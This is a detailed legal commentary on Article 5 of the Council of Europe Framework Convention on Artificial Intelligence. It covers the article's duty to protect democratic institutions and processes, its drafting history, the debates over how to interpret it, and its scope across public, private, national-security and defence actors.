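# Article 5 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: the duty to protect democratic institutions and the rule of law

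## What does Article 5 require of a state?

Article 5 of the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) requires states to protect democratic institutions, courts and public debate against harm done with AI. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU members belong to it.

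The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series (Council of Europe, 2024). The organisation's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A state that has signed (a signatory) becomes a Party, with duties under Article 5, only once it has ratified the Convention and the Convention has entered into force. The Convention had not entered into force by 23 October 2026. The EU can join on the same terms.

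A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets broad duties and leaves each state wide choice in how to carry them out. Because the duties are broad, readers rely heavily on the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the Convention. The report may help readers understand the treaty, but according to its opening note it is not an authoritative interpretation. The Lund University legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a supplementary aid to interpretation. Readers have little else to consult because the negotiating positions of individual states remain confidential.

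### The two paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" that AI systems "are not used to undermine" democratic institutions and processes. It protects their "integrity, independence and effectiveness", which expressly includes the separation of powers, respect for judicial independence and access to justice.

Paragraph 2 requires each Party to have "measures that seek to protect its democratic processes". These processes expressly include individuals' fair access to public debate, their participation in it, and their ability "to freely form opinions". The duty covers the whole "lifecycle" of AI systems, which the drafters describe as running from design to retirement.

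The Explanatory Report says that paragraph 1 of Article 5 "mainly" covers institutions and paragraph 2 "principally" covers processes, so some overlap is intentional. An election commission, for example, is an institution that runs a process, and an attack on its software could fall under either paragraph. The Report also explains why the article mentions opinions. It says that democracy assumes people have agency (they can form an opinion and act on it) and influence (they can affect decisions made on their behalf), and that AI can strengthen or weaken both. As possible public-sector measures, it suggests cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and steps against misinformation and disinformation.

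The paragraphs also differ in that paragraph 2 refers to a Party's own processes ("its democratic processes"), while paragraph 1 omits "its". A reader could infer from this that a Party must also act against people on its territory who use AI to attack another country's parliament or courts. The drafters do not comment on the difference, and it may be accidental.

### Existing law can be enough

The phrase "adopt or maintain" means that a Party does not have to introduce new measures. The drafters chose it so that a state could rely on laws and mechanisms older than the Convention, and they regard the two routes as potentially "equally sufficient". The measures they accept include legislation, non-binding guidance, internal circulars, court decisions and agreements that help an industry regulate itself. A Party may also meet a duty to adopt or maintain measures through appropriate administrative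 means.

The European Union's approach to Article 5 is an example of "maintaining" existing measures. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission recommended that the EU conclude the Convention. It described the duty to protect democratic processes as fully consistent with existing EU laws and proposed no new law for Article 5. It cited the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, and the regulation on political advertising, which includes a transparency requirement for advertisements that AI systems help to disseminate. For democracy and justice more generally, it cited the prohibitions and high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

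A state cannot satisfy Article 5 just by citing its existing laws. Article 1(2) of the Convention requires "appropriate" measures, graduated according to how severe and how probable the harm is. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party first assesses the risks in a given context, then decides whether its existing rules deal with them adequately. For example, an election law from the 1990s might be enough to deal with AI-cloned voices of candidates if it forbids deceiving voters by any means, but if it covers only printed leaflets, relying on it probably would not satisfy Article 5.

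### Is it an obligation of conduct?

International lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to bring about an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, a duty to make a proper effort towards it. A courier who must deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result. A doctor's duty to treat a patient competently is an obligation of conduct, so the patient's death alone does not breach it.

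Article 5 looks like the doctor's duty, especially next to Article 4. Article 4 deals with human rights and requires "measures to ensure" that activities involving AI are consistent with a Party's human rights obligations. Article 5 requires only measures that "seek to" ensure something. The drafters had several grades of wording at their disposal, in both of the Convention's equally authentic languages:

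| Provision | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, human rights | measures to ensure | *des mesures pour veiller à ce que* |
| Article 5(1), democratic institutions | measures that seek to ensure | *des mesures visant à garantir* |
| Article 10(1), equality | measures with a view to ensuring | *des mesures visant à garantir* |
| Article 15(1), procedural safeguards | shall ensure | *veille à ce que* |
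| Article 15(2), notice that one is dealing with AI | shall seek to ensure | *cherche à veiller à ce que* |

Stoyanova calls "seek to ensure" weaker than "ensure" when discussing Article 15(2), and the same comparison holds for Article 5. But Article 15(2) requires the state only to seek the goal, while Article 5 requires it to have measures that aim at the goal. A government that tried to pass a law on AI in elections, lost the vote in parliament and had nothing else in place would therefore be in breach of Article 5, despite having tried.

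The wording of Article 5 suggests that a state has an obligation of result to have measures suited to the aim, but only an obligation of conduct to keep democracy unharmed. If a foreign group floods an election with fabricated videos despite a sensible law and a competent regulator, the harm alone does not put the state in breach. This is an inference, since the drafters did not classify Article 5 as either kind of obligation.

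The Explanatory Report does distinguish obligations of result from obligations of means when it discusses Article 4. Paragraph 38 describes states as free to choose how they implement their international obligations, provided the outcome conforms to them, and calls this "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". On a close reading, the passage concerns the human rights duties that states already have, to which Article 4 refers back.

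Stoyanova finds the passage confusing even there. If the result is that no one comes to harm, she argues, human rights law has never required it. When harm occurs, judges find a breach only after asking whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether a measure could have prevented the harm, and whether taking that measure was reasonable given other legitimate interests. If the result is only that the state regulates, the label is accurate but gives a government little guidance, because it can still choose how to regulate.

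If Stoyanova is right, Articles 4 and 5 are closer than their wording suggests, since neither requires a state to prevent all harm. The more important difference would then be that a Party's performance under Article 4 can be checked against human rights treaties and decades of judgments, while Article 5 refers to no comparable body of law. The three questions about knowledge, prevention and reasonableness would be a natural way to test a state's effort under Article 5, but the Convention does not prescribe them.

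### Deliberate misuse or harmful effects?

Suppose a court introduces software to sort incoming claims and clear a backlog. The software is trained on old files and ranks badly written applications last, so people without lawyers wait years for a hearing. This reduces their access to justice, though nobody intended it. Whether Article 5(1) covers the case depends on the meaning of "used to undermine".

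On the narrow reading, the words "used to undermine" describe a purpose: someone uses AI to weaken an institution. The French text, *utilisés pour porter atteinte*, supports this reading, because *pour* before an infinitive normally expresses purpose. The same phrase appears in the Council of Europe's *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the French version before the Committee of Ministers had it corrected in April 2025. That correction rearranged a phrase in paragraph 2 of Article 5 and left paragraph 1 unchanged. The drafters also used a different term for effects, "adverse impacts", in Articles 1(2), 9 and 16(3). Article 16(3) even combines that term with "measures that seek to ensure", which Article 5 also uses.

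The wide reading covers any use of AI that in fact undermines an institution. Its best support in the treaty is Article 1(1), which sets the aim that activities involving AI be "fully consistent" with democracy and the rule of law. International law requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in light of such aims. The Explanatory Report also gives this reading some support. It describes threats from "users, including malicious actors", which implies that some users are not malicious. It lists misinformation, which usually includes honest error, alongside disinformation. It also calls for the risks to be carefully examined before any potential use of AI in these sensitive settings, whatever its purpose.

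The narrow reading is stronger on the wording alone, because it fits both languages and the contrast with "adverse impacts". The wide reading depends on a general aim and a non-binding commentary. But the choice matters less than one might expect. Paragraph 2 does not contain "used to undermine", so it covers unintended damage to elections or public debate on either reading. Article 16 separately requires measures on adverse impacts to democracy and the rule of law, and would cover the court's sorting software.

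The hard cases lie in between. Suppose the justice ministry learns what the software is doing to people without lawyers and keeps it running. Its purpose is still to save money, but it now knows about the harm. Article 5 does not settle whether that knowledge is enough, or whose purpose counts when one body builds a system, another buys it and a third operates it.

### The eight risks in the Explanatory Report

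The Convention does not define "democratic institutions and processes", and paragraph 45 of the Explanatory Report concedes that no commonly agreed definition exists. The report refers instead to systems of government with the basic features and institutions "common to all democratic countries", which is close to circular. Paragraph 46 is more useful because it lists eight things that AI might endanger. Its list is optional and open-ended, since these are things on which Parties "may wish to focus, for example". The report does not link the items to specific uses of AI, so the illustrations that follow are not the drafters' own.

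- **The separation of powers** between executive, legislature and judiciary. A justice ministry could run the software that assigns cases to judges, and so influence who hears a claim against the government.
- **Checks and balances**, including effective oversight of the executive. A ministry might base its spending decisions on a model that neither parliament nor the state auditors can inspect.
- **The balance between levels of government**, where a country has one. A national government could oblige towns to allocate housing by a central scoring system, although the law gives that decision to local councils.
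- **Political pluralism and fair access to public debate.** The drafters include here the freedoms of expression, association and assembly, independent media and a range of parties. Police in Moscow used facial recognition to find a man who had demonstrated alone in the metro, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in 2023 in *Glukhin v Russia*. Stoyanova counts the case among the closest the court had come to judging AI.
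- **Participation through free and fair elections** and other forms of civic and political life. A cloned voice of a candidate could telephone voters with the wrong polling date, or a faulty matching program could strike eligible people off the electoral roll.
- **Majority rule with respect for political minorities.** A governing party might have a model draw constituency boundaries that leave a minority party with votes but almost no seats.
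- **The rule of law and access to justice.** The drafters mean by the first that public power has a legal basis, that people can foresee how the law applies to them, and that officials do not act arbitrarily. The Dutch government's SyRI system flagged people as possible welfare fraudsters. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.
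- **Judicial independence.** A government could profile judges by their past rulings and use the predictions to decide on promotions.

Several of these items repeat the text of Article 5, notably the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Others, such as the balance between levels of government and the protection of political minorities, appear only in the Explanatory Report. A Party that ignored these others would not break the treaty for that reason alone, but it would have trouble justifying a definition of democratic institutions that left them out.

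Almost every measure against the risks to public debate affects someone's freedom of speech. According to paragraph 48 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters did not intend Article 5 to create, reduce, extend or otherwise modify existing standards on any human right, and they give political advertising as an example. So if a blanket ban on AI-generated campaign advertisements would violate freedom of expression without the Convention, a government cannot justify it by citing Article 5. Article 5 also gives candidates no new right to have such advertisements taken down. Part of this limit is in the treaty itself, since under Article 21 nothing in the Convention may limit human rights that other laws or agreements guarantee.

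Article 5 still adds to human rights law. The committee that studied the case for a treaty in 2020 identified a gap concerning harm to society at large. Stoyanova explains that human rights law is built around identifiable people with specific injuries, while interference with elections or institutions may injure no one in particular. She points to Article 5 as the provision that corresponds to this gap. A legislature is harmed if it can no longer scrutinise a ministry's models, but there may be no individual who can bring a claim.

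### Is the wording too vague to bind?

It may be impossible to show clearly that a state has failed to comply with Article 5, because the article only requires states to "seek to ensure", does not define what they must protect, and gives them a wide choice of measures. Critics raised this concern about the whole Convention before its adoption. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to the draft's "very high level of generality" and "largely declarative nature". It predicted that states would apply the Convention differently, which would reduce legal certainty. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) also noted "very general and abstract provisions" but was more forgiving, since the negotiators had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions.

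The wording is deliberately general. The 2020 study had given three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would accept broad rules more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. These are reasons to write vaguely, but they do not answer the complaint that vague duties are weak.

Stoyanova compares the Convention with the EU's AI Act and argues that the Convention's greater abstraction does not necessarily make its obligations weaker. The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in a listed sensitive area generally escapes the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares for a human assessment. Stoyanova's example is software that helps officials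 examine asylum claims. Its makers can argue that its task is narrow or preparatory, or that its risk is not significant, and if they succeed the high-risk duties no longer apply. The Convention has no risk levels, so a system cannot escape its obligations this way.

A tool that summarises case files for judges might count as merely preparatory under the AI Act. Regardless of that classification, if someone uses the tool to steer judgments, Article 5 requires a Party to have measures that address that use.

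In another respect, Stoyanova's argument, which was about risk levels, applies poorly to Article 5. She expects human rights law to give the Convention's abstract duties their content over time, though she acknowledges that this law is still developing for AI and that the drafting process lowered the Convention's level of protection. Her expectation is reasonable for some parts of Article 5. European judges have long experience with access to courts, the independence of tribunals and free elections, and can apply it to software. But oversight of the executive and the balance between national and local government are mainly questions of constitutional design, on which democracies differ and human rights courts can give much less guidance.

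Article 5 is vague, but some conduct would clearly breach it. A Party with no relevant measures would be in breach on any reading, and so would one whose government profiled judges to promote the loyal ones and did nothing to prevent the practice. Across a broad range of less clear cases, two Parties could respond very differently to the same risk and both plausibly claim to have met Article 5. The EDPS's prediction of divergent application seems right for those cases, and Stoyanova's reply does not remove that divergence.

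## How did the wording of Article 5 change during the negotiations?

The idea of a deliberately general treaty predates every draft of Article 5. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI published its study in December 2020. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*, the study's options included a new protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, changes to existing treaties on cybercrime and data protection, and a new binding treaty.

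A new treaty could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. Stoyanova reports that an ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to people and organisations. One of the study's arguments for a framework convention is that detailed rules for AI might be premature. That may well be true of rules for testing a new kind of software, but the argument is weaker for rules protecting democracy, because the principle that governments should not control judges is much older than AI.

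The first two drafts put the word "Framework" in square brackets in their titles, which formally left open whether the treaty would be a framework convention. The July 2023 draft removed the brackets. It also dropped several rights that the earlier drafts had given to "artificial intelligence subjects" (people whom a system affects), including a right to have a human review certain decisions.

### Five versions of the clause

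CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the Convention between April 2022 and March 2024. Its chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in June 2022 and prepared the *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) the following January. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came out in July, after a first reading. An asterisk marks its democracy clause as a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated December, recorded the outcome of the second reading. The last version, the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), dates from March. The ministers adopted its Article 5 in May with minor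 corrections.

| Draft | What the state must do | What the clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, Article 5(1) | "ensure" that AI is "not aimed at undermining" the listed values | fundamental rights, the functioning of democracy, the rule of law |
| January 2023, Articles 7, 9 and 10 | take "all necessary measures" (Article 7) or "the necessary measures" (Articles 9 and 10) | integrity of democratic institutions, administration of justice, informed decisions, access to public debate |
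| July 2023, Article 6 | take "the necessary measures to ensure" or "to protect" | adds the independence and effectiveness of institutions, judicial independence and the separation of powers |
| December 2023, Article 5 | adopt or maintain "measures that seek to ensure" or "seek to protect" | adds access to justice; wording on manipulation in brackets |
| March 2024, Article 5 | as in December | replaces the wording on manipulation with the ability "to freely form opinions" |

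### The first draft: aims and bans

The June 2022 clause required states to ensure that nobody researched, designed, developed or applied AI with the aim of undermining democracy. The preamble was more specific than any later version, naming "unlawful electoral interference" and "information distortion" among the dangers. Both phrases were gone by January 2023.

In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, objected to the word "aimed". The jurists argued that it made the clause depend on what the producer intended instead of what the system did, which they thought unwise for software that may keep learning. For example, a recommendation system designed only to keep people watching might bury all news of an election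 without anyone intending it. The jurists wanted the clause to also cover AI that would "result in" such harm.

Article 14 of the same draft banned three practices. Public authorities could not use biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions. Nobody could use social scoring to decide access to essential services if it led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. The third ban, the most relevant to democracy, covered any other use of AI by public authorities that was incompatible with the "core values of democratic societies", had no legitimate aim and was not necessary.

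Several governments had doubts about the bans. Japan, an observer state, listed all three among the provisions it considered too ambitious, though it did not list Article 5(1). Malta agreed that states should regulate activities such as social scoring but thought a treaty about a technology was the wrong place to do it. Sweden asked why the chair had chosen these practices. Türkiye, however, found the draft too general and wanted it to include more of CAHAI's work, especially on risk levels and bans.

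The January draft dropped the bans. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that observed the talks, noted in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that states would now only have to provide for the possibility of bans or moratoriums. The adopted text is weaker still, as Article 16(4) requires a Party to "assess the need" for a ban on uses it considers incompatible with democracy.

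The governments' comments on democracy were often general. Switzerland, for instance, wanted the treaty to set an example on human rights, democracy and the rule of law while also promoting innovation. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), a non-governmental observer, proposed more specific wording. It wanted states to guarantee everyone "equal and fair access to public debate" and take account of the public and private bodies that shape this debate. Article 10 of the January draft is nearly identical. The chair probably took it from ENNHRI, although the two texts could have a common source.

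### January 2023: a necessity test for some uses

The January draft had the most demanding duty of any version. Its Article 7 required "all necessary measures" to preserve the integrity of democratic institutions. It also required a competent national authority to assess, before and during use, the necessity, proportionality and risks of using AI to write or revise laws and policies on the respective roles of the executive, the judiciary and other democratic institutions.

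If a justice ministry had wanted to use a language model to help draft a new law on who appoints judges, Article 7 would have required some authority to ask first whether the ministry needed AI for this task at all. The procedure would not have applied to a court that used AI to sort claims, or to a political party that used it in a campaign. Article 7 was also in a chapter on public authorities, so it did not cover attacks on institutions by private actors.

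The July draft dropped the procedure and merged the three articles into one. It also introduced the phrase "used to undermine", which the adopted text keeps. This history bears on whether Article 5(1) covers unintended harm. International law allows interpreters to consult a treaty's preparatory work as a supplementary aid, but here the evidence is mixed. The drafters dropped the word "aimed", which suggests that they wanted more than a test of intention. But they also did not adopt either of two phrases that plainly covered effects, the jurists' "result in" and January's duty to "preserve the integrity" of institutions. On balance, this slightly favours the narrow reading, under which someone must use AI for the purpose of undermining an institution. The evidence is weak because the chair wrote the first three versions and no public document explains the choice.

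### When "ensure" became "seek to ensure"

In July 2023, the articles on human rights and on democracy both required a state to "take the necessary measures to ensure" certain outcomes. By December, the human rights article still required "measures to ensure", but the democracy article required only "measures that seek to ensure". Neither article still included the word "necessary", and both now allowed a state to "maintain" existing measures instead of taking new ones.

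The softer verb therefore appeared between the chair's proposal and the end of the second reading. During those months, the CAI's drafting group was holding informal meetings on unresolved issues, at the committee's request. It is unknown whether the democracy clause was one of those issues or who asked for the change.

The secrecy was partly routine. Stoyanova traces it to the 1960s, when the Parliamentary Assembly asked the Council of Europe to publish the preparatory work on its treaties. The ministers refused, but agreed that a report could explain each treaty without revealing what individual governments had argued. The Explanatory Report follows from that compromise. In 2023 the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality, saying that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat for the states' positions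 in 2025, it replied that they were not publicly accessible.

Other participants thought the CAI restricted access to the drafting more than it needed to. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the restricted zero draft and the comments on it alongside *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. There it reported, citing the news site Euractiv, that the drafting had excluded civil society at the request of the United States, which wanted to keep countries' positions private. The Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who represented the Parliamentary Assembly, described the same arrangement in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She could attend the plenary meetings, but only potential Parties could join the drafting group. By her account, that group settled some of the final compromises so late that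 the plenary had no time for meaningful debate. She was referring mainly to compromises on the treaty's scope, and neither source shows who wanted what in Article 5.

### What happened to "manipulation"

From January 2023 the drafts protected people's ability to reach informed decisions free from "undue influence" or "manipulation". In December this wording was in brackets, with two alternatives: one kept "undue" influence, and the other referred to "harmful and malicious external" influence. The second might have limited the duty to deliberate interference from outside. A domestic party that used AI to find and exploit each voter's anxieties could have exerted undue influence without being external.

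The March text has neither. It names what the state should protect, individuals' ability "to freely form opinions", but not the threat to it. This avoids a difficult argument about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It also means that nothing in the wording of Article 5 contradicts a government that regards manipulative campaigning as ordinary politics. The word "equal" disappeared too. The January and July drafts referred to "equal and fair access" to public debate, but since December the text has referred only to fair access.

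The December draft also contained a bracketed paragraph, expressly linked to Article 5, on measures to make AI-generated content detectable. The adopted treaty deals with identifying such content in Article 8, on transparency, and omits the link to democracy.

### The democracy committee's alternative

In September 2023, between the July and December drafts, the Council of Europe's European Committee on Democracy and Governance (CDDG) proposed a much fuller text in its *Comments of the CDDG on the consolidated working draft* (2023). The committee argued that democracy and the rule of law, though connected, are different concepts and should have separate articles.

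The CDDG's democracy article named "regular, free and fair elections" among the things that AI must not undermine. Under its rule-of-law article, officials who used AI to exercise public power would remain accountable for their decisions and could not defend a decision "solely on the results obtained from the use" of AI. For example, a benefits office could not justify cutting someone's payments only by saying that the system had flagged them. The CDDG also proposed a right of appeal to an independent tribunal and a rule that judicial review must not depend wholly on AI. It put both proposals in brackets and suggested that they might fit better in the chapter on remedies.

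Article 5 contains almost none of this. It remained a single article, and it does not mention elections or set rules for how officials justify their decisions. The December draft added "access to justice", but only as a value to protect, which gives nobody a right of appeal. The phrase may in any case come from "proper administration of justice" in the January draft. The chapter on remedies requires an effective possibility to complain to "competent authorities", but these need not be courts, and the requirement covers only human rights violations.

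The CDDG's ideas are easier to find in the Explanatory Report. In May 2023, at a summit in Reykjavik, the heads of state and government of the Council of Europe's members had adopted the Reykjavik Principles for Democracy. The CDDG summarised the features of democracy that these principles recognise in a list of eight. The first seven, which include the separation of powers, free and fair elections and the balance between levels of government, correspond in the same order to the first seven of the eight risks in the Explanatory Report. The lists differ only in their last item, which is human rights and individual freedoms in the CDDG's list and judicial independence in the Explanatory Report.

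The Explanatory Report also defines "agency" and "influence" almost exactly as the CDDG did in its September 2022 comments on the zero draft. The Explanatory Report very probably borrowed these definitions from the CDDG, though this is an inference from the matching texts, and no published document confirms it. If so, the Explanatory Report took up the CDDG's description of democracy, but neither it nor the Convention includes the CDDG's proposed rules for officials.

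### The Parliamentary Assembly's request

The Assembly had little time to respond. The ministers sent it the draft on 20 March 2024, and its legal affairs committee published a draft opinion on 16 April. The committee proposed eleven amendments, including one to add the words "free and fair elections" to Article 5, paragraph 1. Ævarsdóttir, who wrote the committee's report, pointed out that the Explanatory Report and the Reykjavik Principles already mentioned elections. She also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which regards the right to free elections as crucial to democracy.

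The ministers did not accept the amendment. The practical loss is small, since any sensible reading of "democratic processes" includes elections. Still, a government would have found a mention of elections harder to overlook in the treaty than in a non-binding commentary.

None of Ævarsdóttir's eleven amendments changed the verb "seek to ensure" in Article 5(1). ENNHRI had complained in March that this wording diluted the treaty's commitments, and a conference of non-governmental organisations asked the Assembly to have it replaced with "ensure". Ævarsdóttir agreed with the criticism. She saw no reason to treat the duty to protect democracy differently from the duty to protect human rights, and thought interpreters should read both in light of the treaty's aim of full consistency with democracy. But she had limited her amendments to changes that seemed reasonable given the structure of the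 agreed text.

The draft opinion also suggested interpreting "democratic institutions and processes" in light of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the Reykjavik Principles and the standards of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The Venice Commission's standards are the most useful for Article 5 because the Commission has a rule of law checklist and its work covers constitutional questions that rarely come before a human rights court.

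### Did negotiation weaken the clause?

Stoyanova concludes from the published drafts that negotiation lowered the Convention's level of protection. Her main evidence is the indirect treatment of private actors and the rights and risk levels dropped from the text. Article 5 supports her conclusion with respect to the strength of the duty. Between January 2023 and March 2024, the clause lost "necessary", the prior assessment, the reference to manipulation and the promise of equal access to debate, and it gained "seek to". However, the early drafts are an imperfect baseline because they were the chair's proposals and no government had agreed to them.

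The June 2022 version mentioned only the "functioning of democracy" and the rule of law, while the adopted one adds the independence and effectiveness of institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Some of these additions change little, since the separation of powers would probably count as part of "democratic institutions" anyway. Access to justice adds more, because a lawyer could otherwise argue that it concerns the courts and not democracy. The duty to protect institutions also moved out of the January version's chapter on public authorities, so it can extend to what others do with AI, subject to the separate compromises on private actors and national security.

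The negotiations also broadened the article on accountability. Its July 2023 draft covered only violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms. The adopted version, Article 9, adds adverse impacts on democracy and the rule of law.

The changes mostly gave states more to consider but reduced what they must do. For example, a ministry might want to use AI to help draft a law on appointing judges. Article 5 now names judicial independence, and Article 16 of the adopted treaty still requires measures to assess the risks that AI systems pose to democracy. But the treaty no longer requires any authority to ask, before the ministry starts, whether it needs to use AI for that law.

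## Which actors and activities does Article 5 cover?

Article 5 requires each Party to have measures against certain uses of AI but does not name any actors. Article 3 of the Convention determines whose uses are covered. It limits the scope to activities with the "potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Vote-counting software clearly has that potential, unlike software that orders supplies for a ministry's canteen. Article 3 also sets different rules for public authorities and private actors, and excludes some work on national security, defence and research.

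### Public authorities and their contractors

Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines public authorities to include public bodies at every level, from supranational to municipal, and private persons who exercise official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates responsibilities to it or directs its work, for example through a contract. Article 5 therefore still applies when a town hires a company to run its electronic voting.

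Stoyanova notes that this follows the general international rules on when private conduct counts as the state's own. She expects disputes about what a public power is. One possible test she mentions is whether states have historically performed the function. That test would cover counting votes but would help less with a new task, such as labelling AI-generated videos during an election campaign.

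Political parties are usually private associations, even when they govern, so Article 3(1)(a) would not normally cover a governing party's own campaign. It would cover the campaign if a minister used the ministry's staff and software for it.

### Other private actors

For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in line with the Convention's aims. A Party can either apply Chapters II to VI, which include Article 5, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must explain its approach in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. It cannot exclude companies altogether, because the Convention allows no reservations except one for federal states.

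According to the Explanatory Report, a Party has to do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may use voluntary measures. The Parliamentary Assembly had taken a stricter view in 2020, when it considered companies' voluntary principles inadequate for regulating AI because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight (Ævarsdóttir, 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*).

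Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because a state that applies the Convention's principles to companies still has to choose its own measures, and a state that takes other measures must still serve the same aims. The difference is especially small for Article 5, which requires only measures that "seek to" protect democracy. It is clearer elsewhere in the treaty. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies also needs its measures on identifying AI-generated content (Article 8) and assessing risks (Article 16) to cover them, while a Party that takes other measures could try to protect its elections without either.

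### The declarations so far

As of 23 October 2026, three of the 21 signatories to the Council of Europe treaty had made a private-sector declaration, according to the treaty's register.

| Signatory | Date | Commitment on private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | take "other appropriate measures" |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |

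The EU's declaration is the most recent. Five states signed after Ukraine without making a declaration, and all 18 remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make one.

Norway's declaration is the widest and does not limit the kind of activity. The EU's declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, but does not mention design or development. It names only the AI Act as the means, adding that other EU law "may also apply". This is awkward for Article 5 because the Commission had relied on other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, to protect democratic processes.

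Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording without naming any measure, so readers cannot tell whether the government plans a law, a code of conduct or nothing new. It provides little of the legal certainty and transparency that the Explanatory Report gives as the reasons for requiring declarations.

Switzerland signed in March 2025 without a declaration, but its plans suggest what "other appropriate measures" could look like. The Swiss government's February 2026 press release, *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board*, lists voluntary commitments by industries, codes of ethics and standards as the measures under discussion. In October, Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reported that the government would consult on its binding rules in spring 2027. The general rules will be limited to areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination.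 This could leave out the harm to institutions that Article 5 addresses.

### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, a Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The same binding provision includes the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's "democratic institutions and processes".

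Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report repeats this point and explains that the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, but only as far as the activity relates to national security. Ordinary police work remains covered by the Convention unless national security is at stake. If an intelligence service uses face recognition to find a foreign spy, the search may be exempt, but the Convention applies when police use the same software to identify shoplifters.

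A Party that relies on the exemption does not have to adopt measures under Article 5 or assess the risks under Article 16. The reference to democracy that still applies covers only the Party's own institutions ("its"), so it would not restrain an intelligence service that used AI to influence another country's election, although other international law might.

The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) is broader than the national security exemption. It places "matters relating to national defence" outside the Convention altogether and does not mention democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report traces this wording to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit, and notes that other international law still applies. Neither the Convention nor the report defines national defence. A government whose army tested propaganda tools on its own voters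 would have a reason to call this defence rather than national security, because the national security exemption would require respect for democratic processes.

Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Explanatory Report adds that systems released after such research should in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A state's duties can therefore extend to how a developer built a system before its release.

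### The dispute over scope

The first two drafts covered AI activities whether public or private actors carried them out. Stoyanova reports that the July 2023 draft removed this wording. In December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) still listed three options. Option A had one rule for everyone. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and required only "appropriate steps" for private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle but let states address private risks "progressively".

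The same draft contained four proposals on national security, only one of which mentioned democratic institutions. That proposal covered only "essential" security interests and exempted activities "if" they met the conditions. The adopted treaty keeps the mention of democratic institutions but loosens the other wording. It omits "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which could express an expectation instead of a condition.

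The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign the treaty if it applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They wanted it to cover companies only where a state opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), an American industry letter, argued that binding commitments could derail safeguards already under way in the United States and expose American firms to discrimination by European states.

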